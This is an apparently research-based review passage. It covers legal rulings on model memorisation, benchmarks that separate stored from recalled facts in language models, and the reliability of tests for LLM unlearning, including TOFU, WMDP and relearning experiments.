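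In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik objects that the court stretched the legal meaning of reproduction by applying it to incidental memorisation. The objection concerns what the law should count as a copy, not whether the lyrics were in the model. OpenAI announced an appeal, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

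A week earlier, on 4 November, the High Court in London had decided Getty Images v Stability AI, which concerned the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claims about training because it had no evidence that it took place in the UK. The main remaining copyright question was whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. The judge, Joanna Smith, ruled that it was not, because such a model "does not store or reproduce any copyright works (and has never done so)", as quoted in Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*.

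The judge did find limited trade mark infringement, because some generated images contained Getty's watermarks. Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* describes a sharp contrast between the two rulings, but the cases differed in their evidence as well as the law. Lyrics that match a song for many lines identify that song, whereas a watermark shows only that Getty's pictures influenced the model. Because the watermark appears on a great many pictures, it is no evidence that the model holds any one of them.

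Getty argued that Stability AI would have infringed Getty's copyright by making its model in the UK (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). This argument did not depend on finding a photograph inside the model. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point, describing it as novel and important (High Court, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*). Tobitt (2025) reports Getty's position that an "infringing copy" need not be an actual copy. If that argument succeeds, a model could be an infringing copy because of how it was trained, even if nobody can retrieve a work from it. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists the appeal as pending.

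## WikiProfile: facts that are stored but not recalled

When a model gets a factual question wrong, the fact may be missing from its parameters, or it may be stored there but not recalled. More training text might fix the first problem without helping much with the second. Most factual benchmarks can't distinguish the two because they measure only whether an answer was right.

SimpleQA is a typical example. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced it with 4,326 short questions that were hard for the models of the time. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut it to 1,000 questions after finding wrong answers and heavy repetition, including 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They allowed only one question per source page and removed near-duplicates, so the benchmark tests each fact only once. Another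 language model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in September 2025, with 55.3% correct, followed by o3 with 51.6% and GPT-5 with 50.9%. Claude Opus 4 scored 19.2%, but it attempted just over a third of the questions and got 54.1% of those right. These scores don't estimate how much the models know in general, because Haas and colleagues favoured questions that leading models had answered wrongly.

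*AA-Omniscience* (2025) also penalises wrong answers. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy at its launch, at 39%. When they didn't answer correctly, Grok 4 gave a wrong answer instead of declining 64% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 81% of the time. The penalty separates models that decline to answer from models that guess, but declining doesn't show that the fact is missing from the model.

One part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes only questions whose answers Wikipedia supports, so that models have probably trained on the facts. This applies the weakest version of the provenance criterion, but a wrong answer still doesn't show whether the model learned the fact.

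### Ten questions about each fact

Calderon and colleagues, whose definitions of encoding and knowing came up earlier, built the WikiProfile benchmark to separate the two kinds of failure. It contains ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again.

| Purpose | Questions | What the model has to do |
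|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 2 | Continue the Wikipedia text, which stops just before Paterson's name, or answer a question about the bassist placed after the same text |
| Direct recall | 2 | Name the bassist, once in wording close to Wikipedia's and once in everyday wording |
| Reverse recall | 2 | Name the band that Paterson formed, in the same two styles |
| Recognition | 4 | Answer the four recall questions by choosing from four options |

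A model answers every question eight times, with sampling. It passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are right, so five right, two wrong and one too vague to grade is a pass. The model counts as encoding the fact if it passes either encoding question, and as knowing it if it passes all four recall questions.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and used web searches to reject ambiguous ones. Some reverse questions needed an extra detail to have a single answer. Many films may have premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, for instance, so the question about *There's Still Tomorrow* also names its director. The researchers then reviewed 237 facts on which four leading models had all failed the same question, and removed 43.

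### Five profiles

A model "thinks" when it produces intermediate text before its answer. Calderon and colleagues asked the recall questions with and without thinking, but tested encoding only without it, so that the model had less opportunity to work out the answer. They sorted each model's results into five profiles. The table shows the share of facts in each.

| Profile | Encodes the fact? | Passes all four recall questions? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
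|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts despite having encoded them. With thinking, models trained to think recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall, rather than storage, is now the main obstacle to factual accuracy in leading models. All 13 models they tested date from 2025, so the figures for today's models may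 differ.

They also argue that increasing a model's size mainly improves storage. As the Gemma 3 models grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. But recall failures can only occur on facts a model encodes, and the larger model encodes far more. As a share of encoded facts, direct recall improved a great deal with size, from about 6% in the smallest model to about 47% in the largest.

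### Rare facts and reverse questions

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of five percentage points. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points. The other leading models showed the same pattern. These results suggest that models store most rare facts but have trouble retrieving them, whereas earlier researchers had usually attributed poor performance on such facts to a lack of storage.

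Reverse questions were harder than direct ones for 12 of the 13 models. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. When the models chose from four options, the disadvantage disappeared, and nine models did better on the reverse questions. Calderon and colleagues infer that models link the two names in both directions but fail to produce the answer in one.

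The multiple-choice results are weak evidence for this, because the options allow a model to use the direct link. If the question is which band Paterson formed and Love and Money is one of the options, the model only has to go from that band to its bassist, the order in which it learned the fact. It can also rule out wrong options such as Friends Again, which appears in the question as the other members' former band.

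### How much of the gap comes from the scoring rules

A model must pass one of two attempts for a fact to count as encoded, and all four of four attempts for it to count as known. Suppose a model passes each question independently with probability 0.8, with or without the Wikipedia text.

- It passes at least one of two with probability 1 − 0.2² = 0.96.
- It passes all four with probability 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41.

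The model would appear to encode 96% of the facts and know 41%, even though the Wikipedia text did not affect its answers. If it instead passed every question about 80% of the facts and failed every question about the rest, both figures would be 80% and the rules would create no gap.

Judging by the published figures, GPT-5 seems closer to the first case, at least for direct and reverse questions. If its successes in the two directions were independent, it would pass all four questions for 0.829 × 0.74 ≈ 61% of the facts it encodes. If they overlapped as much as possible, it would pass all four for 74%. It actually passes all four for about 65%.

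The encoding questions also ask only for the second name in the text, never the first. A fairer comparison would leave out the reverse questions. Without them, GPT-5 fails on 17% of the facts it encodes instead of 35%, so they account for about half of its shortfall. The rules could explain much of the rest. A model that passed each question independently with probability 0.91 would pass at least one of two questions 99% of the time and both 83% of the time.

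The different pass requirements could also produce most of the difference between rare and popular facts. Suppose a model passes each question with probability 0.96 for popular facts and 0.89 for rare ones. Requiring one pass in two gives 99.8% and 98.8%, a gap of one point, while requiring four in four gives 85% and 63%, a gap of 22 points. A modest difference on every question would then look like a problem specific to recall.

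The paper's robustness checks cover other choices:

- **Pass mark.** Calderon and colleagues varied the share of right answers needed for a pass. Even at 99%, leading models still encoded nearly all the facts, and recall failures made up a larger share of their errors.
- **Grader.** Graders based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of a sample of 4,160 answers.
- **Number of answers.** With eight answers per question, the share of questions passed varied by about half a point either way when they resampled the answers.
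- **Vague answers.** Three ways of handling partly correct and ungradable answers gave similar results.

None of these checks changes the required number of passes, which is one out of two or four out of four. The researchers compared the two styles of wording in 104 statistical tests and found no significant differences. This shows that neither style was harder overall, but a model could pass 90% of the questions in each style and still fail on different facts in each.

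The unequal rules have a rationale, since one success can be enough to show that a model stores a fact, and one failure is enough to show that it doesn't retrieve the fact reliably. WikiProfile therefore gives a reasonable estimate of how many facts a model can produce in a favourable context but not under every ordinary wording. It doesn't show how much harder recall is without the context, which would require comparing the pass rates on a single encoding question and a single direct question.

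### Whether the Wikipedia text lets a model guess

Calderon and colleagues had no access to the commercial models' training data, so they inferred that a model encodes a fact if it could complete a passage it had probably trained on. But the passage may also help a model that never learned the fact. For example, an introduction to a Glasgow band that names the other members narrows down who the bassist might be.

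To limit guessing, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro choose answers that were hard to guess from the preceding text, and nearly two-thirds of its first choices failed verification. They also turned thinking off. The smallest Gemma model encoded only 14% of the facts, so a weak model can't guess most answers from the passages. But a stronger model may be much better at guessing from the same clues.

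WikiProfile does not include matched controls, which would show how often each model completes such a passage without having learned the fact. Suppose GPT-5 truly encodes a share e of the facts and correctly guesses a share g of the others. Its measured score of 95.3% then equals e + (1 − e) × g.

| Share of other facts it guesses | Share it truly encodes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 20% | 94% |
| 50% | 91% |
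| 80% | 77% |

The finding that GPT-5 encodes most of these facts therefore holds even if the model guessed a fair number of the answers. It would fail only if the passages made most of the answers predictable. Even if it holds, the score does not show that GPT-5 learned the facts from Wikipedia, since many of them also appear elsewhere.

### Why thinking helps

Most WikiProfile questions need no reasoning, so it is not obvious why thinking should help. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations, using the example of where the band Oasis played its first gig, which was at the Boardwalk club:

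- Thinking makes the answers more varied, so the right one is more likely to come up at least once.
- The model works out the answer from other facts, such as that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a well-known club there.
- The model stores the fact, and thinking about the band's early years brings it out, much as the Wikipedia text does.

In models trained to think, thinking also increased how often they were right in nearly all of their eight answers. More varied answers would not have this effect, so variety can't be the whole explanation for these models. By contrast, Gemma models that were only told to reason step by step got more questions right at least once, but fewer right almost every time.

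The evidence against inference is weaker. Thinking recovered less than 20% of the facts that the models had not encoded, compared with 40% to 65% of those they had. But there were only about 40 facts that Gemini 3 Pro had not encoded, and it could not produce them even after reading the relevant passage, so they were probably hard to infer as well. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not rule out inference, but favour recall as the simpler explanation.

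Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. It also reduced GPT-5's disadvantage on reverse questions from nine points to two. A model may therefore meet the retrieval criterion for a fact only when thinking is turned on.

### Correct answers that a model ranks first but never gives

Other researchers have looked for stored facts without supplying the original text. The classifier in *Inside-Out* sometimes ranked the right answer first even though the model never gave it. Gekhman and colleagues score a ranking by pairing every correct candidate with every wrong one and calculating the share of pairs in which the correct candidate scores higher.

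One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The researchers compared each of two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of four wrong ones, for a total of eight pairs. The model's own probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs. When the researchers asked the model whether each answer was true, its replies ranked five pairs correctly. The classifier, which reads the model's internal activity, ranked all eight correctly.

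This test used about 1,700 questions and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The classifier scored higher than the best measure based on the model's outputs for every model and every type of fact. The average advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

To guard against guessing, Gekhman and colleagues took the wrong candidates from the model's own answers, so most were plausible. They trained the classifier on other facts and chose four relations they considered hard to guess: spouse, author, record label and manufacturer. Manufacturer is a doubtful choice because a product's name often contains the answer, as in the Volvo question. The results for the other three relations are more convincing.

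Someone still has to supply the correct answer before the classifier can rank it, so this is closer to recognition than to recall. Choosing the answer the classifier ranked highest among 1,000 samples raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the samples whenever the model had not produced it raised accuracy to 32.0%.

### Answers that disappear after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make a model stop giving answers that it gave before. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice medical questions. Its score on TriviaQA, a general trivia test with open questions, fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its score on the non-medical part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, rose from 64.8% to 65.5%. The two tests cover different facts, so the researchers also asked about the same facts in both formats. Accuracy on the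 open questions fell again, by about 19 points, while multiple-choice accuracy barely changed.

Most of this apparent loss of recall was a change in how the model wrote its answers. Chen and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one. They examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning and incorrectly afterwards. In 77.3% of them, the new answer was too long or in the wrong format. In one example, the model gave the right answer and then added an unnecessary explanation. Adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered 90% of the 300 answers.

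The study therefore gives little support to the idea that models store many facts they cannot recall. It is better evidence that a benchmark score can fall without the model losing any facts. WikiProfile is less prone to this problem because its graders judge answers by their meaning and set aside vague ones.

### The effect of a first letter

People who can't think of a word often recognise it when they see it, and may recall it when given its first letter. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same is true of language models. They gave six open models definitions of 1,503 English and 903 Chinese words and asked for the words. They counted a word as a failure only if the model missed it in all 21 attempts.

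Qwen2.5 72B, for example, answered "isolationism" 21 times when the right word was "unilateralism". It picked "unilateralism" from four options in every order the researchers tried. When they told it the word began with "u", it gave the right answer in all 20 samples.

A model might also succeed simply by trying again, so Xia and colleagues compared the hint with 20 more attempts at the original question. The table shows how often the models produced a word they had failed to name. For Chinese, the hint was the first character.

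| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Same question again | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| With the correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| With a wrong one | 4.8% | 1.3% |

With the correct letter as a hint, the models produced the English words 50 points more often. Asking them to think step by step without a hint also helped, by 31 points in English and 6 in Chinese.

A hint could work by narrowing down the possible answers, without helping the model retrieve a word that it had already linked to the definition. The researchers used several controls to test this:

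- They gave definitions of invented words, along with their first letters. The models produced none of the invented words in 1,600 English trials, so they were not just making up words to fit.
- They gave the first letter of a real word that did not match the definition. The models produced that word for 14% to 21% of the English definitions, and the true answer for 53% to 73% of the same definitions when given its letter.
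- They compared true answers with wrong words that seemed to fit the definition equally well. With the right letter, the English models produced the true answers 62% of the time and the others 33%. This comparison covered only 44 definitions, and the Chinese models showed no clear difference.
- Three annotators checked whether each English definition had only one answer. For the 330 that a majority accepted, the hint still added 50.5 points.

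Even so, Xia and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the model retrieves the word or searches the words it has learned for one that fits both the definition and the letter. Results with the wrong letter don't settle this, because a wrong letter rules out the true answer and should lower the model's score under either explanation. The same problem would arise with Pescarolo's birthplace. Telling a model that the city begins with "N" could help it recall a fact it had learned from his page, but it could also lead a model that had never trained on the page to choose Naples from the Italian cities it has learned about.

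The result may not apply to facts. When the researchers repeated the test on 300 capitals, chemical elements and multiplication problems, the correct hint led the models to give only 2.0% of the answers they had failed to give but could recognise, compared with 1.3% for a wrong hint. The multiplication problems make this a poor test of factual recall, because a model can calculate a product without having stored it. But there is no evidence yet that a first letter would help models recall birthplaces as much as it helps them recall vocabulary.

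The experiment also shows that multiple-choice tests can overstate or understate what a model knows. When Xia and colleagues replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, the English models consistently chose the replacement for 29% to 41% of the definitions, so a model can settle on an option without having learned it as the answer. Failing to recognise a word is also weak evidence that a model hasn't stored it. When given the correct letter, the models produced 49% of the English words they had failed to recognise, compared with 63% of those they had recognised.

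After failing to name a word, the models were about equally likely to report that it was on the tip of their tongue whether or not they could recognise it, so asking a model whether it knows the word doesn't solve the problem. Measures such as how much a model's answers varied could predict whether it would fail to name a word, but could not reliably predict whether it would recognise a word it had failed to name.

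## Unlearning tests: deciding that a fact is gone

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer knows chosen facts. Developers might use it to delete a private person's details, a copyrighted book, or knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. A typical method trains the model further to make the chosen texts less likely, while training normally on other text so that the model stays useful.

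To test unlearning, researchers must show that a model does not know a fact, and the two criteria require different evidence. If a developer erased every effect of Pescarolo's page from the redundant-page model, the model would still answer "Naples". The unlearning would succeed under the provenance criterion but fail under the retrieval criterion.

### Comparison with a model that never trained on the facts

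Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, applied the provenance criterion with invented facts. They had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, fine-tuned models on all 4,000, and then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The benchmark has four sets of questions:

- The forget set covers the authors that the model should forget.
- The retain set covers the other fictitious authors.
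- The real-authors set covers actual writers.
- The world-facts set covers general knowledge.

Only the forget set measures forgetting. The others show how much unlearning damaged the rest of the model's knowledge.

Maini and colleagues also fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the retain set alone. This retain model shows how a model behaves if it has never trained on the authors in the forget set. They compared it with the unlearned model using a measure called the truth ratio:

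truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of a reworded correct answer

The probabilities are adjusted for length. One question is what genre the novelist Carmen Montenegro writes in. The correct answer is historical fiction, and a wrong one is romance. If a model gives the wrong answers an average probability of 0.1 and the correct one 0.5, the ratio is 0.2. A model with no information about her might give 0.3 to both, for a ratio of 1.

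Each model produces one ratio per question. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two sets of ratios by finding the largest gap between the shares that fall below any given value. The test's p-value is the "forget quality" score. A low score means the unlearned model clearly differs from the retain model, and a high score means the test found no clear difference.

A high score is weaker evidence when the forget set is small. With two authors (40 questions), the gap has to reach about 30 percentage points before the p-value falls below 0.05, compared with about 10 points with 20 authors (400 questions). Even so, none of the four unlearning methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached 0.05 with two authors. Some scored well on larger forget sets, but only by making the models unusable, with one answer about an author's career ending in "running running running".

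Forget quality is a provenance standard because it measures the remaining effect of training on particular texts. It makes the same comparison as counterfactual memorisation, but with an unlearned model in place of the one trained on the text. A model can therefore fail by forgetting too much. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) scored forgetting on a scale where higher numbers mean less knowledge of the authors to be forgotten. The retain model scored only 0.31, since it could get parts of the answers right without having trained on them. An aggressive method called GradDiff scored 0.97, but its behaviour was so unlike the retain model's that its privacy score was near zero.

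### Why large models have no such twin

TOFU's retain model takes little compute to train because the invented facts enter in a short fine-tuning stage, which researchers can repeat without the facts about the chosen authors. For a fact learned in pretraining, they would have to repeat pretraining without that fact, which *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a 2026 survey, calls computationally infeasible for modern language models. A developer who could do this would have little use for unlearning, because they could release the retrained model instead.

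A retrained twin is an imperfect standard because twins trained on the same data differ from one another. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, retrained small models several times on the same data without the chosen facts. For a typical model family, random variation in training changed the loss on individual facts by up to 0.93 in nine out of ten cases, or a factor of about 2.5 in probability. For the most variable family, the figure was 2.92, or a factor of about 19. A difference of this size between an unlearned model and one twin therefore doesn't show that any knowledge is left.

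### Benchmarks that only ask questions

Without a twin, testers usually ask questions and look for wrong answers. The best-known example is WMDP, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, written by experts, on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm. Researchers train a model to unlearn the dangerous topics, then check that its accuracy falls towards 25%, the score from guessing among four options, and stays high on a general test such as MMLU. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still measures forgetting this way.

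This is a retrieval standard, so researchers can apply it to any finished model. But a low score shows only that the model doesn't recognise the answers in one format. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) compared twelve unlearning methods and found that multiple-choice accuracy often overstated their success and didn't capture what the models would write in open answers.

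The answer format can even change which method looks better. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of the compression test for memorisation to WMDP questions. When the model only had to choose a letter, two common unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, both slightly reduced its success. When it had to write out the answer, RMU reduced its success on biology and cybersecurity, but NPO tended to raise it above the original model's.

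### Retraining on some facts and testing others

A model that gives wrong answers after unlearning may still have the facts encoded, like the facts in WikiProfile that models store but do not recall. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test for this:

1. Collect facts that nobody could infer from one another, such as the years in which unrelated events took place.
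2. Make the model forget all of them.
3. Retrain it on four-fifths of the facts (628 in each experiment).
4. Test it on the remaining 157.

The retraining text does not contain the answers to the test questions. If the retrained model answers these questions much better than chance, the information must have survived unlearning in its parameters.

Deeb and Roger define complete removal with a counterfactual. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but if it had been founded in 1949, the parameters after unlearning should not be predictably different. This definition is close to Nozick's tracking condition but has the opposite goal, which is that nothing in the unlearned model should depend on the true answer.

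They tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. One made the chosen texts less likely, another (RMU) disrupted the model's internal activity on those topics, and the third trained the model on wrong answers. The recovery rate they report is the unlearned model's accuracy on the test facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

| Facts | Where the model learned them | Recovery rate |
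|---|---|---|
| Years of 20th-century events | Pretraining | At least 88% with every method |
| General knowledge from MMLU | Pretraining | At least 88% with every method |
| WMDP questions, with overlapping ones removed | Pretraining | At least 88% with every method |
| Birth years of invented people | Fine-tuning | Under 35% with two methods, high with RMU |

These rates include lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%. Since guessing gives 25%, the model would have regained about 80% of its advantage over guessing. On the event years, retraining also worked after RMU had damaged the model enough to cut its accuracy on other questions to 25%.

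### Whether retraining supplies the answers

Retraining probably restores the model's general willingness to answer, and the test depends on this. Willingness alone would not help a model choose the right birth year from four options more than a quarter of the time, so if willingness was all the model lacked, the facts were still encoded. An unlearned model can therefore fail the retrieval criterion before retraining and meet it afterwards without having learned those facts again.

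The more serious worry is that retraining teaches something that helps with the test questions. To check this, Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never trained on the invented birth years. Its best score was 31.2%, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing, especially since they picked the best result from several settings and the margin of error was about 5 points. By the same reasoning, a recovery rate below 35% may mean almost no recovery.

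They could not run this control on the other facts, because they had no version of Llama that had never trained on them. Comparing the unlearned model with the original does not solve the problem, since both may learn the same useful patterns during retraining. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's fictitious authors. Its accuracy on the held-out questions improved significantly, although it had never trained on those facts and so had nothing to recover. The answers probably shared patterns that it could learn.

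Such patterns could explain some of the recovery on MMLU and WMDP, but they are less likely to explain the recovery of exact years of unrelated events, where the rate was just as high. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) studied image classifiers and included a full control, a model retrained from scratch without the forgotten images. After fine-tuning on other images alone, accuracy on the forgotten images rose from about 50% to nearly 100% in the unlearned models but stayed at 50% in the retrained one.

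A failure to recover facts is harder to interpret. Deeb and Roger checked whether their test could detect facts known to be still present. They taught a model invented birth years by adjusting only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by adjusting only the second half. Accuracy on those birth years fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83%. The test therefore detected hidden facts in at least one case. It could still miss facts if unlearning had hidden each one in a different part of the network.

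The low recovery rates for invented birth years also raise doubts about benchmarks like TOFU, because facts added by fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining. This evidence comes from a single dataset. An earlier version accidentally gave some people two birthdays, and retraining did recover the facts. Deeb and Roger fixed the error after a reviewer's question, and the result changed.

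### Whether the tests agree

Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 still use both standards. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) compares unlearned models with a retrained one on TOFU and on MUSE, a benchmark of books and news articles. WMDP studies mostly report accuracy instead. Researchers have also begun to evaluate the unlearning tests themselves.

Dorna and colleagues trained 30 small models on TOFU's forget set in various forms and 30 on similar data without those facts. They calculated how often each measure gave a higher knowledge score to a model from the first group than to one from the second, with 0.5 being the rate expected by chance. To test relearning, they also trained unlearned models and the retain model on the forget set. A relearning score of 0.5 means the retain model's score changed half as much as the unlearned model's, which suggests the unlearned model had kept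 some knowledge of the facts.

| Measure | Separating models with and without the facts | Relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Extraction strength (how little of an answer the model needs to complete the rest) | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Word overlap with the true answer | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Word overlap, with paraphrasing | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Probability of the true answer | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Probability, with paraphrasing | 0.71 | 0.98 |

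The truth ratio best detected whether a model had trained on the facts. But models that appeared to have forgotten the facts by this measure changed more than twice as much as the retain model when they trained on the facts again. Matching the retain model's answers is therefore not enough to show that a model stores no more than the retain model does.

Paraphrasing improved one measure in the table and made another worse at separating the models. It is more clearly useful for catching methods that suppress only the wording used for unlearning. Yang and Yeung found that unlearned models could come close to a retrained twin on the original wordings. On new wordings, though, their loss on the removed facts was still 2.82 lower than on facts they had never learned, or about 17 times the probability. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) also found less forgetting when it used a broader set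 of questions. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) reports that earlier turns in a conversation can matter too. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning in one language may not carry over to others.

An unlearning test can also be too strict. Yang and Yeung found that even TOFU's retain model, which was never trained on the forgotten authors, had a loss of only about 0.5 to 2 on questions about them, compared with about 8 on unfamiliar questions, because the style of the answers makes parts of them predictable. When they required unlearned models to do as badly on the forgotten authors as on unfamiliar facts, every model failed, and a model retrained without those authors would have failed too.

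Internal measures usually find more leftover knowledge than questions do. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 398 models that had unlearned TOFU authors. The researchers asked questions that pointed to an author without giving the name, and kept only the questions where the model did not output the name. They then translated the activity in the model's middle layers into words and checked whether the top ten included any part of the name. On a scale where the retain model scores 0 and the original model scores 1, the median was 0.69, and 85% of the models scored above the retain model. The scores broadly agreed with those from a separate method that transfers internal activity between models. The correlation was −0.72, which is negative because that method gives higher scores to deeper deletion.

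Probes do not always work, however. Dorna and colleagues found that probing gave low scores for every model and showed little clear pattern.

Song and colleagues compared their internal measure with retraining by retraining some of the models on a few forgotten authors and testing them on others. They gave the retain model the same retraining as a control. Models with higher internal scores recovered in fewer steps (a correlation of −0.70), so the two tests gave largely consistent results about which models had forgotten least. But the version of the score they had chosen in advance was no better than chance at predicting which individual facts would return (0.504, where 0.5 is chance).

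This may be because unlearning often blocks a route that many facts share, as Song and colleagues suggest, and retraining on a few facts reopens it for others. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports a result compatible with this in small networks, where fine-tuning on unrelated data tended to move the parameters back along the path they had taken during unlearning.

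Song and colleagues also used their internal measure as a training target. The score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that returned after retraining rose from 28% to 39%. The training had apparently made the remaining facts harder for the measure to detect, so a low score is not good evidence of forgetting if a developer has trained the model to achieve it.
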